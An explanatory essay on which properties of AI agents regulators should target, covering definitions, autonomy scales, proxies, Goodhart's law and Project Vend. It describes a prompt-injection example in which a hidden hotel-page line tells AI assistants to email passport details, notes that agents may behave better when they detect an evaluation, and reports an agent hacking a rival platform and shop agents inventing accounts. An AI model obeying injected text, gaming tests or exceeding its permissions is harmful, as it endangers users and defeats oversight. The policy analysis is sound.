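# Which properties of AI agents to regulate, and the evidence for choosing them

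## What AI agents are and how they differ from conventional software

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, make purchases and, in a few experiments, run shops. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot on its own, however, only gives text to a person. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University considers a system that carries out a computer intrusion by itself more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker.

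Governments that want to regulate AI agents need a condition that determines when an agent, or the company behind it, comes under a legal duty, but they have no agreed definition of an agent to start from. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, covers agents only under its general term "AI system". Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026 with a working definition based on some independent planning and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal (reproduced in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir, 2026), but its drafters conceded that there is no consensus.

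Computer scientists have defined agents for decades, sometimes very broadly. A standard 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes thermostats. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent more narrowly, as a system that generates actions towards an objective, has some representation of how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat does not meet the second or third condition. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent as a set of four things, (*G*, *Π*, *M*, *E*): a goal specification *G*; a "policy generator" *Π*, which works out courses of action while the system is running; a memory *M*; and an environment interface *E*, consisting of the actions the agent can take and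 the observations it can receive. This definition excludes language models without memory and robots that follow a fixed path.

CSET and Foster think agency comes in degrees. Osmond and Jego object that the step from chatbot to agent is a change of structure, from a single pass through the model to a repeating loop with tools, and that talk of "levels" hides this. The two views are easier to reconcile than Osmond and Jego allow. The presence of a loop is a reasonable yes-or-no test of whether something is an agent, while how much the agent gets done between human checks is a matter of degree.

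### The loop and its parts

Raji and Bashir use travel as an example of how agents differ from earlier generative AI, which could draft an itinerary but left the customer to book it. A traveller might ask an agent for a two-night return trip from London to Lisbon for less than £600 in total.

The agent receives the goal as an ordinary sentence. The model plans to find flights and a hotel, add up the prices, and book if the total is within budget. The agent searches for flights and finds a fare of £310. It then finds a hotel room at £140 a night, which brings the total for two nights to £590. When it tries to pay for the flight, the airline's website returns an error because the fare has risen to £345, which would bring the total to £625. The model revises the plan, and the agent searches for hotels again. It finds a room further from the centre at £115 a night, which reduces the total to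 £575, and pays for both. An agent may repeat this cycle of planning, calling a tool and revising the plan based on the result a few times or thousands of times.

An AI agent that books a trip depends on four things that people often confuse. The *model* is the trained network. It takes in text and produces text, and by itself it can't look anything up or buy anything. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. To look up a fare, the model writes a short structured request naming a tool and the details to pass to it. The scaffold reads the request, runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The *tools* here are the flight search, the hotel search and the payment function. *Permissions* determine what those tools may do on the traveller's behalf, for example by limiting spending on the card or requiring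 a person to approve any payment.

Different organisations usually control these parts. A developer trains the model. A deployer, such as a travel company, uses the agent in its own activities, and often chooses the tools and sets the permissions. Osmond and Jego conclude from this division that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older one running in a loop with write access to a database has a good deal. Even a complete description of the model is therefore not enough to determine what the agent can do.

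Foster also distinguishes capability from authority, a distinction familiar to lawyers. The travel agent can spend £2,000 if it is connected to a card with that limit, even though the traveller authorised only £600. Conventional operating systems track which user a program is running for, but they cannot represent authority that applies to one purpose but not another.

### Who chooses the ends and who chooses the means

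*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labour using two terms from Miehling and colleagues. Goal autonomy is the freedom to set the ends, which on the paper's account only the human user has. Solution autonomy is the freedom to choose the means, which the user grants to the agent. Our traveller decided on Lisbon and £600, while the agent chose the airline and decided to compromise on the hotel when the fare rose.

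Reed and colleagues argue that solution autonomy creates a problem for regulators because a firm can set a lawful goal and its agent can pursue it by means nobody at the firm expected. Employers are already responsible for staff who use their own judgement, but Reed and colleagues reject the comparison because they think agents are harder to predict than employees. They say an agent may confuse correlation with cause or have a different appetite for risk from the firm that uses it, and its explanation for a decision may have no connection with how it reached that decision.

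The line between ends and means is less firm than the terms suggest, because the vaguer an instruction is, the more of the goal the agent supplies. "Less than £600" doesn't specify whether a departure at four in the morning is acceptable, so an agent that books one has decided part of what the traveller wanted as well as how to get it. Foster raises the same difficulty as a set of open questions, including whether an agent may create subgoals and which constraints a subgoal inherits.

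### Five differences from conventional software

A conventional program could run the same errand. A programmer would tell it to search certain airlines, sort by price, reject any total above £600 and otherwise pay. If the fare rose at the checkout, the program would do whatever the programmer had written for that case, or stop. Foster writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Plenty of older software runs unattended for months, such as the programs that keep a cluster of computers in a specified state, but it applies corrections that a developer wrote in advance. Software on a spacecraft made its own plans 25 years ago, as Foster acknowledges, but engineers first had to specify the possible actions and their effects. Present-day agents work with websites and tools that nobody has modelled for them. A regulator's inspector can therefore examine a conventional program's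 procedure before release, but not an agent's procedure for a particular trip, because the agent works that out only after somebody asks for the trip.

The same request can also lead to different actions on different days. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) breaks consistency into three parts: whether repeated attempts at a task reach the same outcome, whether they take similar paths, and whether they cost about the same. An agent can consistently reach the same outcome by different paths, so a compliance auditor cannot assume that it will repeat the sequence of actions recorded in one log. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer interfaces, examines three possible sources of variation: chance (in the model's choice of words and in the environment), ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan. It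 uses a strict measure, pass^*k*, the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on one task has a pass^5 of only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, if the attempts are independent, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability.

Text that an agent reads can change what it does. Suppose a Lisbon hotel's web page contains a line, in white text on a white background, instructing AI assistants to email the guest's passport details to a certain address. A conventional program would store or display that line. An agent processes it the same way it processes the traveller's instructions, and may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Foster attributes it to a general loss of the boundary between data and commands. Older programs have a related weakness, in which an attacker enters a database command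 in a web form, but programmers have a standard fix because the software can mark which characters are data. Agents have no equally reliable way to separate data from commands, and ordinary security tools may not detect the attack because no one has broken into anything.

Errors can accumulate over a long task. When a conventional program fails, an engineer can often find the one faulty instruction. Foster describes agent failures with no single faulty step, in which a series of locally reasonable decisions added up to a bad result. If each step goes right 99 per cent of the time and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, a task of a hundred steps will be free of errors only about 37 per cent of the time. But good agents do repair mistakes. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, exchanging 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the best performers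 show no decline over the year. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the test, turning $500 into about $15,500 on average over five runs. Accumulating error is therefore a risk to test for in each agent, since it can no longer be safely assumed of all of them.

Finally, an agent's behaviour changes when its tools or context change, even if nobody alters the model. With only a search tool, the travel agent can just give advice, but the same model can spend money once it has a payment card. Memory has a subtler effect. After a month of notes about the traveller's dislike of early flights, the agent may begin to treat comfort as more important than the budget. Reed and colleagues borrow the phrase "runtime behavioural drift" for this kind of change, which builds up through use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that such drift fits poorly with the AI Act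 because the Act rests on the tacit assumption that regulators can define a system's boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks then stay fairly stable.

### What remains ordinary code

Engineers can still limit and record what an agent does, because the scaffold, permission system, access controls and log are conventional software. If the card has a limit of £600, the bank declines a payment of £625 however the model has reasoned. If the scaffold records each tool call, the record shows what the agent did, whatever the agent later reports. Osmond and Jego argue that regulators should look at these parts of the system, and list system prompts, permissions, sandboxing (isolating the agent from other systems) and orchestration code as the mechanisms that make up an agent's autonomy.

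Unlike the other items on that list, a system prompt, which is the deployer's standing instruction to the model, works only so far as the model follows it. An agent told in its prompt never to spend more than £600 could still try to, and a card limit would block the payment. Such limits stop an agent from exceeding its permissions but don't prevent foolish choices within them, such as booking a non-refundable room in the wrong city for £575. They can also have flaws, and Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 press report of an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself.

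### An agent in charge of a shop

In the best-known public demonstration of an agent at work, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs had one of those models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as manager under the name Claudius. The agent could search the web, keep notes, set prices, talk to customers on the office messaging system, and email humans to ask for physical help. Its instructions were to make a profit and not to go bankrupt.

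Claudius was competent at several parts of the job. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, set up a pre-order service when a customer suggested one, and refused requests for harmful goods from staff who were trying to make it misbehave. But it lost money. When an employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that it had made up. It also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic staff, who were almost all of its customers. When someone pointed out that this made little sense, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

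Then, on 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told that it could not wear clothes, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security staff. The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Anthropic could not explain what had triggered the episode or exactly how the agent recovered.

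In December, Anthropic published a second report titled *Project Vend* (2025). The project now used newer models and better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic gave much of the credit to making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic noted that it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until a member of staff told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at less than the California minimum wage. It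 never had access to a payment system, so every purchase had to go through a human.

The system succeeded in one office but failed in the next, at the *Wall Street Journal*. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish after reporters there took charge of it. They stress that no single faulty output explains results like these. The problems occurred throughout the period of operation, which makes them hard to catch with rules that examine one decision at a time.

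These are anecdotes about a few shops that used older models and whose customers were often trying to trick the manager, and they give no failure rate. But the same mixture has appeared again with a later model and more money. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff. The one-line goal left nearly every business decision to Luna. It also wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while an employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. By August 2026 the shop had not yet made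 a profit.

### Four dimensions and a problem for regulators

Claudius and the travel agent are both agents, and so is a self-driving car under most definitions. To compare such different systems, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reviews seven definitions from computer science and draws four dimensions from them. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment, and it depends on what the agent can do there and how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is how far an agent can break a large aim into parts, order them and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which the agent works well.

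The four properties need not increase together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, the same autonomy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, yet AlphaGo can affect nothing outside a game. A Waymo driverless car has more autonomy than either and far more physical effect, but it is narrower than a chatbot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that a model's profile changes with the tools and environment people give it. In the travel example, a higher card limit increases the agent's efficacy but not its autonomy. Removing the step where the traveller approves each payment increases its autonomy instead.

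A rule has to name something that an official, a court or the company itself can observe. Some of these properties are easy to observe. Anyone with access to the configuration can read a card limit or see whether a payment needs approval. Generality and goal complexity are not written down anywhere, so somebody has to infer them from tests. Because the properties vary separately, a threshold on one will miss agents that are low on that property but high on another. A rule about autonomy alone could cover the Go program but miss an agent that requests approval for every transfer from a tired employee who always grants it.

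## What makes a property a good target for regulation

A property can be easy to observe and still have little to do with the harm that lawmakers want to prevent. In 1959 the US aviation regulator barred anyone who had turned 60 from piloting a commercial airliner. The harm it wanted to prevent was a crash, the property that might cause one was declining health or skill, and the rule's trigger was a pilot's sixtieth birthday. People can dispute the harm, the property or the trigger while accepting the other two. A fit pilot of 61 who objects to the rule is objecting to the trigger, and may well agree that sick pilots should not fly.

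Rules about AI agents have the same parts. Suppose a legislature wants to stop agents from spending people's money without their consent. The harm is the lost money. The property might be an agent's ability to pay without anyone's approval, and the trigger might be access to a payment account with a limit above £500. An agent with a limit of £499 is hardly any safer, so the trigger is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for a risk that is hard to measure.

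Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the law routinely uses proxies, and that relying on one is not in itself a flaw. They also separate what triggers regulation from the duties it imposes. Their proposal would regulate a developer once its spending on AI research passed a certain level, but the developer's duties might concern something quite different, such as monitoring for sabotage by insiders. Proxies become less reliable when lawmakers use one to stand in for another, and definitions built this way can easily stop serving their purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of training compute, which stands in for a model's capability, which in turn stands in for risk.

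### Rules, standards and proxies

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) used the pilot rule to compare three ways of writing the same policy. The regulator could ground pilots at 60, ground any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident", or ground pilots with certain combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors, set out in published tables. Diver judged each version by its transparency (whether the words have a definite meaning for their readers), accessibility (whether people can apply it without much effort) and congruence (whether the results match the aim of the policy).

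Each version has a drawback. The age limit is easy to understand, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may miss some who should stop. The "unreasonable risk" version stays close to the rule's aim, but two inspectors could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use. Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem. An exemption for pilots over 60 who are "reasonably healthy" is vague, while one for those who can run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Diver proposed estimating the social costs and benefits of each wording and choosing the one with the greatest net benefit.

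Lawyers call the age limit a rule and the "unreasonable risk" version a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, distinguished them mainly by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to interpret. A rule is more worthwhile when many similar cases will come up, because the drafter does the work only once. Kaplow treated complexity as a separate matter, so Diver's complicated tables still count as a rule.

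In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend regulating the most advanced AI systems mostly through broad principles at first, under close supervision, and adding specific rules as regulators learn more. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and that developers are better placed than regulators to invent safety practices. They concede that anyone who rejects such assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

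That advice suits the duties a law imposes better than the trigger that determines who has them, because a company has to know whether a law applies to it before it can comply. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that legal definitions must be precise, based on the EU principle of legal certainty and the US doctrine against vague laws. He also wanted definitions that courts can apply with little effort and that survive technical change. He concluded that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" were too broad and too vague to set a law's scope. A workable law for agents could combine a precise trigger with a broader duty. For example, it might require any company whose agents can make payments without approval to take reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised spending.

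### Seven tests for a target

The most basic test is whether the property is causally linked to the harm. Research has established a clear relationship between blood alcohol and crash risk, so the American limit of 0.08 per cent has a sound basis. By May 2019, 18 states had passed similar laws for THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marijuana Use and Highway Safety*. These laws make it illegal to drive with a specified concentration of THC in the body, whether or not the driver is impaired. But the US road safety agency wrote in a draft report, quoted in *Marijuana Moment*, that the concentration of the drug in blood "does not correlate to driving impairment". A THC limit can therefore lead to convictions of safe drivers and fail to catch dangerous ones.

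A property can contribute to harm and still be poor at separating risky cases from harmless ones. Movement contributes to fatal car crashes, but a rule triggered by movement would cover all traffic. Bank regulators have used size to decide which banks need stricter standards, because the failure of a large bank does more damage. Congress later raised the general threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply the standards to banks with at least $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank then failed in 2023 with a little over $200 billion. KSL's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs, itself in bank failure* quotes the Federal Reserve's view that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. This one failure doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong, because raising it also spared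 many smaller banks the cost of compliance.

Officials must also be able to measure the property at a reasonable cost. US law, for example, limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that the measurement must come early enough to be useful and that outsiders must be able to check it. A developer can estimate its computing budget before training a model, but it can count users only after release, when it can no longer change how it gathered the training data. Where companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, as they did under an earlier New York law on AI, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing is exempt or breaking the law.

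A property is a good target for regulation only if the party that must comply can control it. The US Clean Air Act requires permits for certain new or expanded plants that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. The operator can reduce emissions because it decides what equipment to install. Fining the town downwind for the same emissions wouldn't reduce them, because the town doesn't run the plant. Osmond and Jego worry that poor definitions of agents will place duties on parties that lack this kind of control. For example, if a company takes a freely downloadable model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database, the model's developer can't withdraw that access.

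A regulated property should also be hard to game. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in diesel cars that turned on the full emissions controls only when it detected an emissions test. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

A property is a better target if it stays stable after approval, because a measurement of a changing property can soon be out of date. The ABA Banking Journal reported, for example, that supervisors did not fully appreciate Silicon Valley Bank's vulnerabilities as the bank grew in size and complexity. Agents can change much faster than banks, since a deployer can add a tool in an afternoon. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore doubt the AI Act's assumption that risks are fairly stable. An unstable property can still be a target if the regulator measures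 it again after each important change.

Finally, the measurement must lead to a remedy. Better measurement would not have fixed one of the problems that the Federal Reserve (2023) found in its review of the Silicon Valley Bank failure: even when supervisors identified vulnerabilities, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) draws on cybernetics, the study of control systems, to combine several of these tests in one criterion. A regulator can keep a legal condition within bounds only if the condition is measurable, something measures it, a rule turns the measurement into a decision, and an intervention follows. Drink-driving law meets all four requirements: alcohol concentration is measurable, a breath test measures it, a legal limit determines which readings are too high, and a police officer can take the driver off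 the road.

Agents often lack the sensing channel, even when their deployer keeps detailed logs. Janssen imagines two agents at a financial firm, one allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and the other allowed to message the trading desk. The log shows that both acted within their permissions, but it can't show whether confidential information reached the traders unless it also records what kind of information each agent handled and whether the message drew on the documents. Janssen argues that good evidence must meet this condition, but accepts that a record could meet it and still be false. He reasons from four examples and has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would work from different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results. The condition also applies only to yes-or-no findings about particular events, so a regulator would need other evidence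 to judge how robust or fair an agent is in general.

Some of these tests matter more than others. A rule can't change anything if the responsible party has no control over the property, or if measuring the property doesn't lead to a remedy. A property that separates risky cases from harmless ones poorly is more tolerable, because the harm from misclassifying cases depends on how burdensome the duty is and how bad the missed cases are.

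### A trigger as a classifier

A trigger sorts agents into those that a duty covers and those that it doesn't. Like a medical test, it can err in two ways, by missing a dangerous agent or by flagging a harmless one. The numbers in the following example are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents, 50 would cause serious harm if nobody regulated them. Trigger A catches 40 of the 50 but also flags 200 harmless agents. Trigger B catches 25 and flags 40 harmless ones. Critics of A would object that five out of every six agents it flags are harmless, and its supporters would reply that B misses half of the dangerous ones.

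Let *M* be the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false flag. Assume for now that the duty always prevents the harm when the trigger catches a dangerous agent, and ignore the burden of applying it to those agents. The total loss is then 10*M* + 200*F* under trigger A and 25*M* + 40*F* under trigger B. The loss is smaller under A when 15*M* is greater than 160*F*, or when *M*/*F* exceeds about 10.7.

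If a miss costs £1 million and a false flag costs £50,000, the ratio is 20, and A costs £20 million while B costs £27 million. If a false flag costs £200,000 instead, the ratio falls to 5, and A costs £50 million while B costs £33 million. The same method gives the cost of regulating none of the agents (50*M*) or all of them (950*F*).

| Cost of a miss divided by cost of a false flag | Cheapest policy |
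|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | No rule |
| 1.6 to 10.7 | Trigger B |
| 10.7 to 75 | Trigger A |
| Above 75 | A duty on all 1,000 agents |

Better data would improve the counts in this example but would not settle the ratio, because *M* and *F* fall on different people. Misses hurt the victims of a harmful agent, while false flags hurt developers and their customers, including customers who never get a useful product. Two officials could agree on every count and still choose different triggers because one considers an injury more serious than the other does, or thinks harm to bystanders should weigh more than lost profit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls such choices thorny normative trade-offs and considers regulators the most legitimate actors to make them. It also recommends that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them, because the risks of AI are so hard to estimate.

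The break-even ratio depends heavily on some of the missing facts. If only 5 in 1,000 agents were dangerous and both triggers kept the same error rates, A would be worth its extra false flags only at a ratio above about 112. At the original prevalence, the break-even ratio doubles to about 21 if the duty prevents only half of the harm from the agents it covers. People who disagree about triggers may therefore be disagreeing about how common dangerous agents are, or about whether the duty works.

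### When companies respond to the measure

The counts in the example would change once the law took effect, because companies would respond to the trigger. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks had tried to control inflation by choosing monetary measures with a stable relationship to it, and that the relationship broke down once the measures became targets. Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

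*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways in which this can happen:

- In the regressional form, the proxy matches the goal only roughly. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get tall players, but seldom the best ones.
- In the extremal form, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. A trigger based on today's agents may say little about much more powerful ones.
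- In the causal form, the proxy accompanies the harm without causing it. If agents with long logs have more accidents only because they do longer jobs, shortening the logs will prevent nothing.
- In the adversarial form, somebody manipulates the proxy on purpose, as Volkswagen did.

A Japanese fuel economy rule produced a response that was legal and less dramatic than Volkswagen's. The rule set easier targets for heavier cars, and the targets fell in steps, so a manufacturer could sometimes qualify for an easier one by adding a little weight. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) examined how car weights bunched around the steps and found large distortions, with about one car in ten made heavier in response to the policy. Heavier cars generally burn more fuel, so the added weight worked against the purpose of the rule.

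How badly a measure fails depends partly on its largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the error, or gap, between a measure and the true goal. If very large errors are extremely rare, the cases with the highest scores will still tend to be good. If the errors have a long tail, meaning that huge ones occur now and then, the highest scores will come mostly from those errors. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful. Regulators rarely know in advance how often very large errors will occur.

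Regulators can look for properties where it is hard to improve the measurement without fixing the problem. A toy maker that wants a lower lead reading generally has to take lead out of the toy. Volkswagen had a cheaper way to pass emissions tests, because its cars could detect a test and pollute less only while it ran. An agent that recognises an evaluation could likewise behave better during it than in ordinary use, even if nobody planned this. Measures that companies calculate for themselves are even easier to game. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that a limit on estimated risk may encourage artificially low estimates. Stricter checks help, but they can be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if companies keep their models just under a technical threshold, regulators will start auditing how they train them, at considerable expense and without a matching gain in safety.

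### Acting before the causal link is clear

Research on causes takes time, and agents may do damage in the meantime. Under the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applying this precautionary principle to agents would relax the causal test when the possible harm is severe enough.

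Another argument for acting early is that the evidence may never appear otherwise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed regulating models that might have dangerous capabilities, but acknowledged that somebody must assess a model before knowing whether the law covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think much of the value of regulating the most advanced AI lies in helping governments and the public recognise dangerous properties as they emerge. Companies hold most of the relevant information, so a regulator that must prove danger before asking for records could wait a long time.

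The case against precaution is also serious, because delay can harm people too. If an agent that checks hospital prescriptions would prevent deaths, a rule that keeps it out of hospitals for two years will let patients die, although nobody will be able to name them. The principle that governments should avoid serious harm under uncertainty therefore counts against some regulation as well as for it. It can also justify almost anything, because anyone who imagines a terrible enough harm can set *M* high enough to favour a duty on all 1,000 agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan, despite their interest in early evidence, warn that a rule with too wide a scope draws scarce expert staff away from the most worrying systems and may hold back innovation. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that companies may move to countries with lighter rules.

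Precautionary rules also tend to stay in force after the uncertainty that justified them is gone. The 1959 age limit for pilots was virtually unchanged when Diver wrote about it in 1983, and Congress didn't raise it to 65 until 2007.

A light duty is easier to defend than a ban, but a low cost is not enough to justify it. Suppose the duty in the invented example were only to register the agent, at a cost of £5,000, and a miss still cost £1 million. The ratio of *M* to *F* would be 200, far above the break-even ratio of 10.7 at which the wider trigger A becomes cheaper. But if registration prevents only one harm in twenty, the break-even ratio rises to about 213, and B is still slightly cheaper. A would then be justified only by what the regulator learns from the register, such as how many agents of each kind are in use and which ones later cause trouble.

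Precaution is therefore most convincing for duties that produce evidence and are easy to undo, such as registration, record-keeping and incident reports. Bans and heavy penalties need more support, namely a known mechanism that could produce the harm and good reason to think the damage would be hard to reverse. The cannabis limits show the danger of attaching a penalty to a number before anyone knows what the number means. A precautionary trigger should also lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and the law should provide a way to replace it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to change the metric as well as its threshold. Agencies can usually make such changes faster than legislatures, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, although a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. A legislature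 can get some of both advantages by naming the harm in the statute and letting the agency choose and revise the measure.

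## Autonomy as a target

A law can use an agent's autonomy in two ways. It can impose extra duties on a company once its agent reaches a certain degree of autonomy. Or it can apply on some other basis and limit the agent's autonomy, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment. Both approaches require a way to tell how autonomous an agent is.

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The best-known scale today, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, divides driving automation into six levels.

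### Two scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels to agents of every kind. They use "principal" for the person or people an agent acts for.

| Level | What the agent can do | Driving level it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 No autonomy | Acts only as the principal dictates | The driver does everything |
| A.1 Restricted | Carries out a single automated task, while the principal directly oversees the rest | One system assists the driver |
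| A.2 Partial | Carries out a range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control | The car combines several automated functions, and the driver stays engaged |
| A.3 Intermediate | Performs most tasks independently but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | The car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over |
| A.4 High | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight outside them | The car drives itself in specific conditions and needs no driver there |
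| A.5 Full | Performs all tasks without oversight or control | The car drives itself in all conditions |

The two columns match less well than they seem to. Driving is one task, and engineers can specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. Nobody has a list of "all tasks" for a general-purpose agent, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether it performs most of them.

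*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its five levels only on the role left to the user and ignores the range of tasks. It illustrates them with one agent that has the same model and tools at every level and gets the same request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they divide the work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which parts of the literature deserve more attention. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but cannot take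 over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, who hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs consent for an action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

Only the design of the interaction differs between the five versions, so Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy does not simply increase as models improve. Other researchers have adopted both scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, reuses the levels from restricted to full autonomy, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five user roles.

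### One agent, two answers

Suppose the travel agent plans and books a trip to Lisbon itself, asking the traveller only to approve the payments. It is at level 4 of 5 on the user-role scale because the traveller is an approver, and at A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it relies on the traveller for the critical decision. The numbers differ, but the descriptions of the two levels match fairly well.

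Now suppose the traveller wants the agent only to buy a seat on a particular flight if the fare drops below £150, and lets it do so without asking. The traveller can read the log and switch the agent off. This agent is at level 5, the top of the user-role scale, but at A.1 on the other scale because it carries out a single automated task. Feng and colleagues give a similar example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision.

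The scales differ because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels rise with the range of things an agent does as well as with the absence of oversight. A law that applied from A.4 upwards would not cover the fare-buyer, while one that applied at level 5 would cover both the fare-buyer and the calculator.

Another difficulty is that most of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels describe what an agent "can" do, which may differ from what it is allowed to do. An agent might be able to book a whole holiday unaided even though its deployer makes it ask before every click. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two are handled separately at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent is technically capable of, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. They then decide how much autonomy to allow it, considering the possible impact, whether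 people can reverse its actions and who will answer for them. The five levels they can allow run from "hands on", where a person calls the agent for each task, to "mind off", where people only set policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay in the lowest three.

The allowed level is the more useful of the two ratings for a regulator, because a deployer sets that level and can lower it the same day, but can do little about the underlying model's capabilities.

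### Reading the code

An inspector can learn something about an agent's allowed autonomy without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on applications built with AutoGen, a popular free framework for making agents. They read the scaffold's code and graded each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how freely its component agents interact, whether it consults a human, and how well people can observe it.

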